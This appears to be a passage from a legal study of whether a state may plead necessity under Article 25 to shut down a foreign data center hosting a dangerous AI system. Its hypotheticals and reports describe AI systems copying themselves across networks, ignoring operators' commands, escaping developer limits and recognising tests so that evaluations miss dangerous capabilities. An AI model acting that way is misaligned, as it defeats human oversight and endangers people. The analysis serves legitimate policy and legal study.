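Paragraphs 15 and 16 of the International Law Commission's commentary cover proof of the peril. The peril has to be "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible", and it must not be merely contingent. But the Commission recognized that experts often disagree about matters such as conservation or the safety of large structures, including about whether a peril exists. Some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

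The two halves are consistent if they concern different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a dam has a widening crack, and engineers disagree about whether it will fail in a week or a month and how many villages the water would reach. They would still agree that the dam is in danger, and a state could probably plead necessity for an urgent step to relieve the pressure. Its plea would be much weaker if there were no crack and the engineers disagreed about whether dams of that design ever fail. Much of the argument about AI resembles the second case, which weakens State A's position.

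The phrase "at the time" helps State A. Even if investigators later find that a fault would have stopped the system anyway, State A can still succeed if the evidence it had, and could reasonably have obtained, clearly pointed to a catastrophe. Sincere fear alone is not enough. Mueller argues that whether states attack each other's AI projects will depend less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. That may well be true, and it is one reason the law requires more than belief.

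Neither the Commission nor any of the governments in the CCDCOE's collection gives a numerical probability that the catastrophe must reach. Arimatsu and Schmitt say that the threat must be objectively likely or already under way, and the Netherlands says the damage must be "imminent and objectively verifiable".

Suppose State A's experts agree that the system has a 5 percent chance of killing a million people and a 95 percent chance of killing nobody. The expected toll is 0.05 × 1,000,000, or 50,000 deaths. Many governments would go to great lengths to prevent that many deaths, and someone who judges policies by their expected results would treat this risk as seriously as 50,000 certain deaths. But there is a 95 percent chance that State A would be disabling a foreign data center to prevent deaths that were never going to happen. If a court asked whether the evidence established that people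 were going to die, it would have to answer no.

State A can reply that a peril is a risk. Passengers on a ship with a fire in the engine room are in peril even if crews put out 95 percent of such fires. On this view, State A has to establish only that the 5 percent risk exists, and it has done so. Germany's position gives this view some support, since it holds that the more important an interest is to the basic functioning of a state, the lower the threshold for a grave peril should be. If the gravity of a peril depends partly on how certain the harm is, as Arimatsu and Schmitt think, a very important interest might justify acting on a fairly low probability.

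The reply is respectable, but it would probably not persuade a tribunal if State A has only the number to support it. Germany seems to have been discussing how bad the harm must be, not how likely. A 5 percent chance also seems to fit the Commission's word "contingent". Reasoning from the expected toll, moreover, sets no minimum probability. A one in 100,000 chance that an AI system will kill five billion people also comes to 50,000 expected deaths, and a pessimistic enough expert could assign that chance to almost any large AI laboratory. Fearon makes a similar point about strategy, arguing that if we may credit AI with any power that physics allows, the only rational course is to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. A plea meant to be exceptional can't rest on reasoning that would justify that.

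A 5 percent estimate for a ship fire can be based on records, but for a runaway AI system it would probably be an average of expert guesses. If these ranged from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, the expected toll would be anywhere from 1,000 to 300,000. State A would do better to leave out the average and show the court evidence that, like a fire on a ship, the danger is already present: the system has copied itself to other machines, has ignored its operator's commands, and is trying to order dangerous materials. With such evidence, a tribunal might not insist that catastrophe was more likely than not.

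State A might also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious or irreversible harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. Even if that is right, it gives State A a reason to regulate AI and press other states to do so, but it doesn't follow that State A may break an obligation to State H on the same evidence. Article 25 requires more proof because a mistake would harm another state.

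### How soon the catastrophe must be

The peril must also be imminent. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity" and said that it goes far beyond possibility. But the Court allowed that a distant peril can still be imminent once it is established that the peril is no less "certain and inevitable" for being distant.

The second route sounds promising to those worried about long-term dangers from AI, but it requires more certainty the further off the danger is. A state might use it against slow poisoning of its groundwater, where chemists can say what will reach the wells and when. State A probably could not use it against a research program that might produce a dangerous system in five years, because too many people, including the researchers, could change course in the meantime.

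Arimatsu and Schmitt report that the Tallinn experts took a more flexible view, under which a peril is imminent when a state is about to lose its last chance to prevent it. In the experts' example, a state has reliable intelligence that a group is going to launch a sufficiently serious cyber operation, and may lose the chance to stop it unless it acts promptly. Arimatsu and Schmitt think the same reasoning could apply however distant the harm.

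This is probably State A's best argument on timing. Suppose that the AI system will finish copying itself to thousands of machines around the world on Friday, that nobody will be able to remove it afterwards, and that any deaths would come next year. It makes more sense to count the days until Friday, when State A loses its last chance to act, than the days until the first death, because a rule that required State A to wait until next year would forbid it to act while acting was still useful.

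But the last-window view is about when a state may act on a danger it has already established, and it does not lower the standard for proving that the danger exists. The Tallinn experts assumed that the state had reliable intelligence that an attack was going to happen, whereas State A may know only that a system is escaping and have to guess what it will do next. If guesses were enough, the window would always seem to be closing, since an AI project is nearly always easier to stop today than next month.

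The speed of AI development makes this worse. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss David Abecassis's objection that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. If it takes days or weeks, State A can easily show that it had to act immediately, but it will have had little time to gather evidence. If it takes longer, State A can gather evidence for months, but State H will ask why it did not spend those months negotiating.

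A state can still plead necessity after the harm has begun. Arimatsu and Schmitt, like the Tallinn experts, reject the idea that a state must stand by once a peril has materialized. State A could then prove the peril much more easily, but some of the people it wanted to protect would already be dead.

### The evidence in late 2026

State A could start with general evidence that AI systems can become dangerous. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts to inform governments and published in February, found that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so an evaluation might miss a dangerous capability. State H would cite the finding that AI systems lacked the capabilities to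 escape control. State A would answer that AI develops so quickly that a finding from February may be out of date, and that reassuring test results are weaker evidence of safety when models are better at recognizing tests.

State A could also point to incidents. The OpenAI agent that reached the live internet in September is useful evidence that a system can get past its developer's limits, even at a leading company. But it is not evidence of impending mass death, and the company was able to stop the run. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that disruptive and damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies and governments build AI into more of their systems. If that happens, the growing record would help State A show that loss of control happens. It might also help State H if engineers were able to end nearly all the incidents by switching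 something off.

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. More than a third of the researchers in a 2022 survey cited by Druzin and colleagues thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey predates every leading model in use today, so its results are mostly of historical interest. Druzin and colleagues also say that most experts who warn of an existential threat do not claim that it is highly probable, only that nobody can rule it out. That is a good reason for caution, but it comes close to conceding that the danger fails the test in paragraph 15, where the Commission rejected dangers that are "merely apprehended as possible". In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage thinks that an international crisis or worse is the likely result of the way companies and governments now develop AI, while Mueller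 thinks it unlikely, at least in the near term, that AI will take over military systems and start wars by itself.

Disagreement of this kind does not defeat State A's plea, since the Commission expected experts to disagree. The larger problem is that all this evidence is about AI in general. It supports the claim that some system could cause a catastrophe, but State A has to show that the system in State H's data center was going to cause one.

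The best evidence would come from inside the project, such as logs of what the system did, records of commands it ignored, or a message from the operator asking for help. In the standing example, State A might get some of this, because neither the operator nor State H has a reason to hide the problem once it becomes an emergency. The operator might still delay sharing it out of embarrassment or fear of being sued.

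State A would have to rely on spying for evidence about a rival's secret project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) contends that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM proposal assumes. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* discusses an earlier proposal to halt dangerous AI development by agreement and, if necessary, by air strike. One of the assumptions it identifies is that there is some level of progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt in time. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest the start of fully autonomous AI research as such a level. They also suggest inspections of data centers, which would give a state much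 better evidence to show a court than a spy's report.

Without inspections, State A's most convincing evidence might be an intercepted message or a source inside the laboratory. If it won't reveal how it got that evidence, it may be unable to establish legally what the system was doing.

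## Averting AI catastrophe as an interest of the international community

Suppose an AI system in State H's data center is helping someone design a disease that would cause most of its deaths in crowded countries with few hospitals. State A's own people are probably safe, because State A is rich, remote and able to close its borders. It still wants to shut the system down and plead necessity, though the interest it would be protecting belongs mostly to people in other countries.

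Article 25 seems to let a state plead necessity to protect an interest of the international community. Paragraph 1(a) protects "an essential interest" without specifying whose. In paragraph 15 of its 2001 commentary, the International Law Commission extended the plea to the interests of the international community as a whole. But the Commission adopted this wording late and explained it briefly.

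### How the Commission dropped "of the State"

The 1980 draft was narrower. A state could plead necessity only to protect an essential interest "of the State", and the only interest it had to avoid harming was that of the state to which it owed the obligation. A tribunal would therefore have weighed one state's interest against another's.

James Crawford thought that this worked badly for obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to all other states at once. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999) gives his example, the South West Africa cases. Ethiopia and Liberia had sued South Africa over its rule of the territory that is now Namibia, and South Africa implicitly argued that apartheid there was necessary for good governance. Apartheid there did not harm Ethiopia or Liberia individually, so a tribunal that weighed South Africa's supposed interest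 only against theirs would have left out the people who were suffering. Crawford proposed a small change to the article to deal with such cases.

His example concerns the people a breach harms, and it matters less to State A, whose main obligation is to State H. A decision the drafting committee made a month later would matter more. Its chairman, Candioti, told the Commission that many members wanted states to be able to invoke necessity for the community's essential interests as well as their own, if the wording guarded against abuse. The committee had therefore removed the words "of the State" from paragraph 1(a). According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2605th meeting* (1999), Candioti added that there would have to be "some relationship" between the acting state and the interest it was protecting, which the commentary would make clear.

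The Commission's commentary on the final Articles does not mention any such relationship. State A could argue that the Commission had decided against the condition. State H could argue that the condition was part of the compromise that secured the wider wording, and that nobody recorded a decision to drop it. State H probably has the better argument, but the condition does not limit State A very much because nobody defined it.

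Governments also disagreed about who belongs to the community. Tomka, who chaired the drafting committee, reported in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) that several governments wanted the phrase "international community of States as a whole". The committee left out "of States", partly because states can owe obligations to entities other than states. The shorter wording helps State A a little, since something can be a community interest before governments have voted to call it one. In practice, though, most of the evidence a tribunal could consult would be what governments have said and done.

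The Danube judgment is a more serious problem for State A. The Court treated the conditions for necessity as customary law, but it did so in 1997, two years before the committee widened them. It worked from the old draft and described the essential interest as one belonging to the state that commits the act, so the judgment supports the narrower plea.

Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, a 2012 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, considers even that support thin. The Court cited only the Commission's draft as authority, and the Commission then cited the Court. The Commission lacked even this circular support for the extension to community interests. Sloane also finds that tribunals tend to treat the Articles as if they were a widely ratified treaty, so a tribunal would probably apply the 2001 wording to State A without examining its origin. If it did examine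 the origin, State H could reasonably argue that this part of Article 25 was a proposal for new law.

### Seals and halibut

States have very rarely broken an obligation in order to protect something that belonged to everyone. The two incidents in the commentary that come closest both involved hunting at sea.

One example is Russia's 1893 ban on seal hunting in waters that no state controlled and no international rules covered. The Russian foreign minister told the British ambassador that the approaching hunting season made "immediate provisional measures" absolutely necessary, and he offered to negotiate a longer-term arrangement with Britain. The International Law Commission treats the natural environment of those waters as the essential interest Russia was protecting.

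State A would want its case to resemble Russia's, because the deadline was obvious, the ban was temporary, and Russia offered from the start to replace it with an agreement. But Russia may not have been pleading necessity, and its foreign minister called the measures "essentially precautionary". In 1999 Crawford considered writing the precautionary principle into the article on necessity and decided against it. Russia also had a financial interest in protecting the seals, since many of them bred on its islands and it profited from their skins.

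The United States lost a similar argument in the same year. It told an arbitral tribunal in Paris that it held the seals of the Bering Sea in trust for mankind and could protect them from British hunters on the high seas. The tribunal decided that the United States had no right to protect the seals beyond the ordinary three-mile limit, and it drew up hunting regulations that bound both countries. The case was not about necessity in the modern sense, but the arbitrators preferred common rules to unilateral action by a state that claimed to be acting for everyone.

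In 1995, Canada seized the *Estai*, a Spanish fishing ship, on the high seas. Canada had passed a law the year before declaring that fish stocks on the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, were "threatened with extinction". The regional fisheries organization had adopted conservation measures, but Canada considered them ineffective. Canada said it had to arrest the ship to stop Spanish crews from overfishing Greenland halibut. Spain replied that concern for conservation could not justify the arrest, because it violated the convention that had set up the fisheries organization, to which Canada was a party. The European Community protested that nothing could justify the arrest.

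Spain took the case to the International Court of Justice, which held in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction, so nobody ruled on who was right. Canada and the European Community had settled by then. Canada agreed to release the ship and repeal the regulations that applied its law to Spanish and Portuguese vessels, and both sides reserved their legal positions. The Commission writes only that necessity was "apparently an issue" in the case.

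State A should expect to hear Spain's argument. If an international body already deals with the problem, a state that finds the body slow or weak cannot easily claim that acting alone was the only way. State A is better off than Canada in one respect, because no international body is responsible for stopping a runaway AI system.

Neither incident shows that a state may act purely for others, because Russia and Canada both had an economic stake in the animals they were protecting. The harm they did was also modest. British hunters lost access to some seals, and a Spanish company temporarily lost a ship, whereas disabling data centers could cut hospitals off from their records.

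### What the community's interest adds

If the AI system clearly threatens State A's own population, State A gains little under paragraph 1(a) by also citing the international community's interest, because its own interest is already essential. The wider interest might help it later, when a tribunal weighs the harm the shutdown prevented against the harm it caused.

State A gains much more from invoking the international community's interest if it knows that a disaster is coming but not where. Suppose the AI system is certain to disable the power grid of one country out of twenty for several months, and each is equally likely to be hit. State A, as one of the twenty, faces a 5 percent risk, which a tribunal might well find too low to establish a peril to State A. If State A may plead on behalf of all twenty, the relevant risk is 100 percent, because one of them is certain to lose its grid.

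State H could object that one country's power grid is that country's interest and not the interest of the community as a whole. This is a fair reading of paragraph 15, where the Commission mentioned the interests of the acting state, its people and the whole community, but not those of another single state. The objection is much weaker for a pandemic, which would not stay in one country, or for an AI system that is copying itself from network to network. It is strongest against a state whose real worry is a rival, because the international community has an interest in not being wiped out but no obvious interest in which country builds the best AI.

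If State A is in no danger, as in the example of the rich and remote country, the answer depends on what "some relationship" means. A remark by Crawford in June 1999 suggests an undemanding reading. The United Kingdom had asked whether the defence of distress should cover police officers who cross a border to rescue someone from a mob. According to the International Law Commission, Crawford said that necessity ought to cover them instead. The officers in the British example were nearby and able to help, and the example did not depend on any tie between the victim and the officers' country.

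On that view, State A's ability to stop the system could be enough of a relationship. Most people would accept this if an asteroid were going to hit the southern hemisphere and the only country with a suitable rocket were in the north. But any country with good telescopes could check the asteroid's path, whereas only a few people can check what is happening inside State H's data center. The police rescue also does the neighbouring state almost no harm, so it is weak support for disabling a country's public services.

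A rocket that pushed the asteroid too weakly could move the point of impact from one country to another, so the second country would want a say before the launch. Other countries would also want a say before a government sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Nearly every state has joined a treaty that calls climate change a common concern of humankind. Yet if the spraying reduced rainfall elsewhere, farmers there could accept that a cooler planet was in everyone's interest and still deny that this government was entitled to choose the remedy. The government would also have trouble proving that there was no other way to limit warming.

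If the system threatens only one other country, State B, then State B can plead necessity for itself and borrow State A's cyber unit to carry out the shutdown. This is simpler than having State A plead necessity on State B's behalf. Under Article 6, when a state places one of its organs at another state's disposal, and the organ exercises that state's governmental authority, its conduct is attributed to the borrowing state. The shutdown would then be State B's act, in defence of its own people, provided State B is in charge of the operation. If State A plans and runs it and State B is in charge only in name, the act is still State A's.

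Crawford argued that a state pleading necessity acts in its own interests, or in other interests "of concern to it", and should therefore bear the financial consequences as far as is fair. On this view, State A would have to pay even if it had acted to protect the whole world. The Commission allowed for compensation because a state should not defend its own interests at an innocent country's expense. That reason is less persuasive when most of the benefit goes to others, perhaps including State H, but State H should still not have to bear the whole loss. The fairest solution may be for all the countries that benefited to share the cost, though nothing in the Articles obliges them to.

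### Whether governments treat AI catastrophe as a shared concern

State A does not have to prove that governments share a position on AI, since the interest it is protecting is human survival. But if governments had said that an AI catastrophe was a concern for all of them, State H would find it harder to argue that the system on its territory was a purely domestic matter.

Governments have described AI catastrophe as something close to a shared international concern. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognized that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United Nations General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024, although the resolution focused on sustainable development and left out military uses. In August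 2025 the Assembly created a regular dialogue among governments and a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarize the evidence on AI. The September 2026 agreement between the United States and China on a channel for AI incidents is more practical evidence of shared concern, because governments do not usually set up a channel for incidents they regard as purely domestic.

State H could point to evidence that averting AI catastrophe is not an interest of the international community. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That September a White House official, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. No treaty requires states to prevent an AI catastrophe or allows one state to act on another's territory to prevent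 one. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The lack of a binding rule does not defeat State A's argument. In July 1999 the drafting committee considered whether the community's essential interests were the same as those protected by peremptory norms, the most basic rules of international law, and concluded that they were broader. The International Law Commission recorded that a community interest "might or might not be a peremptory norm". If such an interest need not appear in a peremptory norm, it probably need not appear in a treaty either.

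The content of the statements is more awkward for State A. The countries at Bletchley described many AI risks as international and concluded that international cooperation was the best way to address them. This is good evidence of a common interest, but State H would cite the same passage to argue that State A should have consulted other governments before acting. The duty to try cooperation first applies to any plea of necessity, but it is harder to avoid for a state that claims to act for everyone than for one defending its own citizens, which can at least explain why it did not wait for others to agree.

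### The self-appointed guardian

The main objection to treating the prevention of AI catastrophe as an interest of the international community is that any state powerful enough to disable a foreign data center could claim to be acting for humanity. Suppose State A leads the world in AI and State H is second. State A shuts down State H's best data center and says it has averted a catastrophe. The shutdown also protects State A's lead, and State A may sincerely believe that both results are good. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell which was its main motive.

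Sloane raises this worry more generally. National legal systems can safely allow a defence of necessity because they have courts and legislatures to keep it under control. International law has few reliable equivalents, and Sloane doubts that a general defence is prudent without them. The worry is greater for community interests, since a claim about humanity is easier to stretch than a claim about a state's own coast or treasury. Claims to intervene on humanitarian grounds have the same weakness. Belgium invoked necessity for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960, and the Commission chose to leave the lawfulness of forcible interventions of that kind outside Article 25. A reversible remote shutdown probably isn't force, so that exclusion would not apply to it, but the reasons for suspicion are similar.

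Under Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that has suffered no injury may complain if another state breaches an obligation owed to the international community as a whole. The Commission left open in Article 54 whether the complaining state may also take countermeasures, because practice was limited and governments were divided. It would be odd if State A could act against an innocent State H in the community's name when it might not be allowed to do the same to a wrongdoer.

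Legally, State A is not the sole judge of its own plea. One reply is that calling itself a guardian would therefore achieve nothing, but this assumes that a court would hear the case. The International Court of Justice can decide only disputes that the states concerned have agreed to submit to it. In May 1994, about ten months before it seized the *Estai*, Canada changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes over its fishery measures, so the Court could not hear Spain's case.

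In 1999 Crawford proposed an article that would have required a state pleading necessity to inform the other state, with a tentative provision on settling disputes. The final chapter on these defences omits it. State A could make up for this by offering, on the day of the shutdown, to go to arbitration and by giving its evidence to other governments. If it claimed to have acted for the whole world but refused to show anyone its evidence, a tribunal or other governments would have good reason to doubt the claim.

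Review also comes too late to protect State H's patients, so the other reply to the objection is to require permission before a state acts, either in a treaty or from the Security Council.

After Britain bombed the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, states negotiated a convention that lets a coastal state take measures on the high seas against a foreign ship that threatens its coast with serious oil pollution. The coastal state must normally consult the ship's home state first, keep its measures in proportion to the danger, and pay for any damage beyond what was reasonably necessary. A convention on runaway AI systems could have similar rules, with an exception for emergencies that leave no time to consult. If State H joined, it would have agreed in advance to a shutdown that followed the rules, and State A would not need Article 25. But the oil convention deals with ships at sea, and governments would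 find it much harder to accept foreign intervention in data centers on their own soil. The states most likely to host a dangerous system might also refuse to join.

The Security Council could authorize a shutdown without State H's agreement. Lukashuk, a member of the International Law Commission, noted in 1999 that the Council's resolutions take precedence over a state's other obligations, so an act based on a resolution is lawful even if it would otherwise breach them. The Council can act quickly when its members agree, but each of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, has a veto. The Council is therefore least likely to authorize a shutdown in these countries, where much of the world's most advanced AI is developed and a shutdown might matter most.

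If State A asks the Council for permission and one permanent member vetoes the resolution, State A will argue that it tried to cooperate and had no option left but to act alone. State H will answer that the body responsible for international security considered the danger and did not approve the shutdown. How the members voted, and why, should matter. If fourteen members accepted State A's evidence and the veto came from State H's closest ally, the failed resolution would considerably help State A's case. If most members examined the evidence and found it unconvincing, State A could hardly claim to be acting on behalf of the international community.

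## What counts as serious impairment, and whose interests count

Suppose State A proves that the AI system was about to kill people and that nothing short of the shutdown would have stopped it. State A can still lose under paragraph 1(b) of Article 25 if the shutdown seriously impaired an essential interest of a state to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. Some lawyers, however, would let a great enough danger outweigh that harm. The International Law Commission did not define "seriously impair".

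### A working definition

The closest guidance on serious impairment comes from the other half of the necessity test, where experts and governments have described how badly a danger must threaten a state before it can plead necessity. The Tallinn experts refer to an interest left "largely dysfunctional", the Netherlands excludes mere inconvenience, and Germany accepts that loss of function can qualify. Together, these positions give a usable definition. An act seriously impairs an essential interest if it goes well beyond inconvenience and destroys the interest or leaves it largely unable to function, whether or not it causes physical damage.

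Borrowing the definition in this way assumes that one measure fits both states. Spáčil (2022), in *Plea of Necessity: Legal Key to Protection*, quotes Michael Schmitt, the general editor of the Tallinn Manual, for the view that a state may not act on necessity if it would place another state in "comparable peril". Comparing perils requires measuring them on the same scale. A single measure is also fairer, because if State A would call it grave to lose its own pension system for a month, it can hardly tell State H that the same loss isn't serious.

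Spáčil also reproduces the Tallinn experts' examples of cyber operations harmful enough to support a plea of necessity. They include operations that cripple a state's banking system, ground flights nationwide, stop national pensions and other social benefits, or alter health records in a way that endangers the population. The experts had in mind harm to the acting state, but the acting state should not inflict harm on the same scale on anyone else either. State A may be about to do so by disabling the data center, because State H uses it to pay benefits.

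A lower threshold for harm to State H is defensible, because to impair something is to weaken it, and a hospital system running at half speed could be seriously weakened without being largely dysfunctional. Arimatsu and Schmitt do not go that far, but they would treat harm as serious when in doubt, because a state that pleads necessity is exempting itself from the law. It seems about right to measure both states' losses on the same scale and give State H the benefit of the doubt.

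The Dutch statement in the CCDCOE collection could be read as stricter still. It first rules out "serious interference" with another state's essential interests, but a few paragraphs later it rules out any interference. The second version is probably shorthand, since the first appears in the formal list of conditions. Taken literally, the second version would defeat the plea even if the only effect on the other state were that a hospital's records loaded slowly for an afternoon.

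### What decides the matter for a data center

Whether an impairment is serious depends more on the service the machines provide than on the sector it belongs to. Spáčil contrasts taking down a hospital's website, which is an inconvenience, with cutting the hospital's power, which harms patients who depend on its equipment. He takes a similar contrast from Schmitt, between disrupting a doctor's appointment system and disrupting blood banks during a natural disaster. All four examples involve health care, so State H has to show what its doctors could no longer do once the records went offline, such as check a patient's drug allergies.

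The length of an outage matters too, but so does its timing. A two-day outage of the benefits system might delay no payments in the middle of the month but leave families without food money at the end of it. State A also cannot prolong the outage as a precaution, because necessity excuses the outage only while the peril lasts.

A backup site can reduce the harm from a shutdown from disastrous to minor, provided that it works and State A leaves it running. If the AI system has copied itself to the backup site, State A will have to shut down that site too, leaving State H no better off than if it had no backup.

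The remaining factors are the share of national capacity disabled and whether any data is permanently lost. Losing one data center in forty may have little effect on a large country, while a small country may host all its government systems in a single data center. Permanently losing data such as a land register is worse than an outage of almost any length. State A should therefore prefer suspending the machines or cutting their network connection to wiping the disks, if either would stop the system.

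Suppose State H has 200 hospitals, and 60 of them keep their records in the data center. When State A shuts it down, 45 of the 60 switch to a copy within hours, and the other 15, or 7.5 percent of the country's hospitals, work from paper for six days. A tribunal would probably not call this serious impairment unless patients died or the 15 included, say, the country's only burns unit. If there is no copy, all 60 hospitals, or 30 percent, lose access to their records until the machines restart, which is much closer to serious impairment. If the shutdown also corrupts the records, those hospitals lose their patients' histories permanently, and a tribunal would almost certainly call that serious.

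State A may also misjudge the harm, for example by expecting a two-hour outage when the restart takes two weeks. The International Law Commission let a state rely on the evidence reasonably available at the time to judge the peril, but it made no such allowance for the harm. The test in Article 25 is whether the act impairs an interest, not whether the acting state expected it to. State A can cite paragraph 17 of the commentary, where the Commission called for "a reasonable assessment of the competing interests", which suggests that an honest and careful mistake might count in its favor.

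State A must be more careful when it has more time. In *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, Lahmann (2023) imagines malware that will burst a Norwegian gas pipeline within hours. Specialists trace it to a server in a town near Moscow and think they can destroy the server, but they cannot find out who owns it. If the server also held a clinic's records, Norway would learn this only afterwards, and a tribunal might forgive the harm. A tribunal would be less forgiving if State A had watched the data center for weeks and never asked what else was running there.

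### The owner's loss and the state's loss

The company that owns the data center will usually lose the most money, but it will also have the weakest argument for serious impairment, because one company's losses seldom harm the state. It may lose rent, customers and a very expensive AI model without any effect on State H's essential interests.

A loss can also be trivial for the data center's owner but serious for the state. If the state's benefits agency rents one rack of servers and that rack is disabled, the owner may lose a few thousand dollars while a million people go unpaid. A tribunal that measured the harm by the owner's accounts would underestimate this loss, and it would overestimate a loss that was serious for the owner but trivial for the state.

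Article 27 leaves open the question of compensation, so losses that fall short of serious impairment still matter. State H could ask for the cost of restarting its services even if the outage was too short to defeat the necessity plea.

### Whether sovereignty is itself an essential interest

State H can argue more simply, without relying on hospitals, that the plea fails because its sovereignty is an essential interest and State A violated it by breaking into the data center.

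Spáčil notes that Schaller counts territorial integrity and political independence among a state's essential interests. This is plausible, and few governments would disagree. But if every violation of sovereignty seriously impairs these interests, no state could ever successfully plead necessity for a shutdown abroad, because the violation it needed to excuse would always rule out the plea. Article 25 could still apply when a state fails to pay a debt or abandons a dam, but not when it fights a forest fire on its neighbour's land, which is an example the Commission used.

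Norway and the Netherlands do not read the article that way. Norway's 2021 statement, in the CCDCOE collection, gives the example of a state that destroys or disrupts a hostile cyber operation running on a third country's infrastructure. Norway accepts that this may violate the third country's territorial sovereignty but says that necessity may excuse it under certain conditions. The Dutch government says necessity might justify "deploying offensive cyber capabilities against another state". Lahmann's pipeline example would also make no sense if violating another state's sovereignty were enough to rule out the plea.

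The better answer to State H is that sovereignty can be an essential interest even if not every breach seriously impairs it. A trespasser who crosses a farmer's field violates the farmer's property rights but does not seriously damage the farm. State A's shutdown breaches a rule about State H's territory, but State H still governs the country, makes its laws and can switch the machines back on. The impairment would be serious if State A stayed inside State H's networks for a year and decided which programs could run there, or if it shut down so many government systems that State H could no longer carry out its decisions.

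State H might reply that AI has changed what sovereignty depends on, but it would have a stronger argument if it pointed to the effects on its hospitals. Kurosaki reports that by January 2026 more than 50 countries had nearly 130 initiatives to build AI capabilities free of foreign control. He also argues that a state that loses its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, loses the capability itself. If State A erased State H's only national model, State H would have a real complaint about its independence. The complaint is much weaker if State A only suspends the machines, and a population does not yet depend on its state's ambition to be independent in AI.

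### What State H's losses are compared with

Whether State A has impaired anything by shutting down State H's data center depends on the baseline, the situation with which State H's losses are compared. Suppose the AI system is going to wipe every disk in the data center on Friday, as a side effect, and State A shuts the building down on Thursday. Compared with Wednesday, State H has lost its services, but compared with what would have happened without the shutdown, it has lost one day of service and kept its data.

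The choice of baseline matters only when the AI system also endangers State H. If the system was going to kill people in State A but not disrupt State H's hospitals, State H's services would have kept running, and the result is the same under both baselines.

State H will argue that impairment should be measured against the situation before the shutdown. That baseline is on record, while the alternative is a prediction that nobody can now test. It also suits a rule meant to protect a country that has done nothing wrong, since State H can point to services that worked until a foreign government stopped them. The Articles use a similar comparison in Article 35, which requires a state making restitution to restore the situation that existed before its wrongful act. ICSID's *Award* (2015), the World Bank arbitration center's decision in the von Pezold case about Zimbabwean farms, quotes that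 article.

Under this baseline, a rescue can count as harm. In the Commission's forest example, a state might have to cut down a strip of its neighbour's trees to stop the fire. If the strip would have burned within the hour anyway, it seems perverse to say that the state harmed its neighbour by felling it. State A would say the same about disks that would have been lost within a day.

State A will therefore argue that impairment should be measured against what would have happened otherwise. To impair something is to make it worse, and the natural way to tell whether an act did that is to ask what would have happened without it. Lawyers routinely ask this when they calculate damages. One issue in *Von Pezold*, according to ICSID's case summary (2021), was whether the farmers' land was worth less than it would have been without Zimbabwe's unlawful measures.

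The *Torrey Canyon* is the closest thing to a precedent, but it does not settle the question. The tanker was already a wreck when Britain bombed it, so Liberia, the flag state, lost little on either baseline, and nobody would say the bombing seriously impaired its interest in its shipping. State H's data center, however, is still working on Thursday, and its destruction is only a forecast. Britain also offered no legal justification for the bombing, so the case shows only that other states tolerated it.

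State A's baseline is dangerous because the worse the catastrophe State A says it prevented, the less harm it can be found to have caused. If State A says an AI system was about to kill everyone on Earth, then on that baseline State H had no future interests to impair, and paragraph 1(b) no longer limits what State A may do.

The same problem arises if a tribunal works with probabilities. Say the shutdown deprives State H of services for 10 days, and the AI system, left alone, had some chance of taking the same services down for 90 days. On average the shutdown helps State H if that chance is higher than 10/90, or about 11 percent. If State A claims the services would have been down for 1,000 days, the chance only has to be higher than 1 percent. State A's experts would estimate both the chance and the length of the outage, and they would have a strong incentive to make the estimated outage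 long.

A tribunal could accept State A's baseline on strict terms. State A would have to prove the loss State H was going to suffer as clearly as it must prove the peril itself, and showing some chance of loss would not be enough. It would get credit only for services it proved would have failed, and only from the date they would have failed. If the AI system would have wiped the disks a year later, State A still deprived State H of a year of service, or a year to move its records somewhere safe. If any of this was doubtful, the tribunal would use the situation before the shutdown as the baseline instead.

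On these terms, State A could use the argument in the Friday example if it had logs showing that the system had scheduled the deletion, but a general theory that uncontrolled AI destroys whatever it runs on would not be enough. The argument also covers only what State H itself would have lost. Preventing deaths in other countries does not reduce the harm to State H's hospitals, so those deaths are relevant to whether the danger outweighs the harm, not to how much harm there was.

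### Other countries' records

Data centers often serve people in other countries. A cloud company may serve a whole region from one hub because that is cheaper than building in every country. Some governments also keep copies of their records abroad.

Estonia was the first to set up what it calls a data embassy. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg on hosting Estonian data and information systems, and the bill to approve the agreement went before Luxembourg's parliament that September (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi portant approbation*, 2017). According to e-Estonia (2020), ten datasets were to be backed up there, including the court system, the treasury's information system and the land, business and population registers. Monaco launched its own data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

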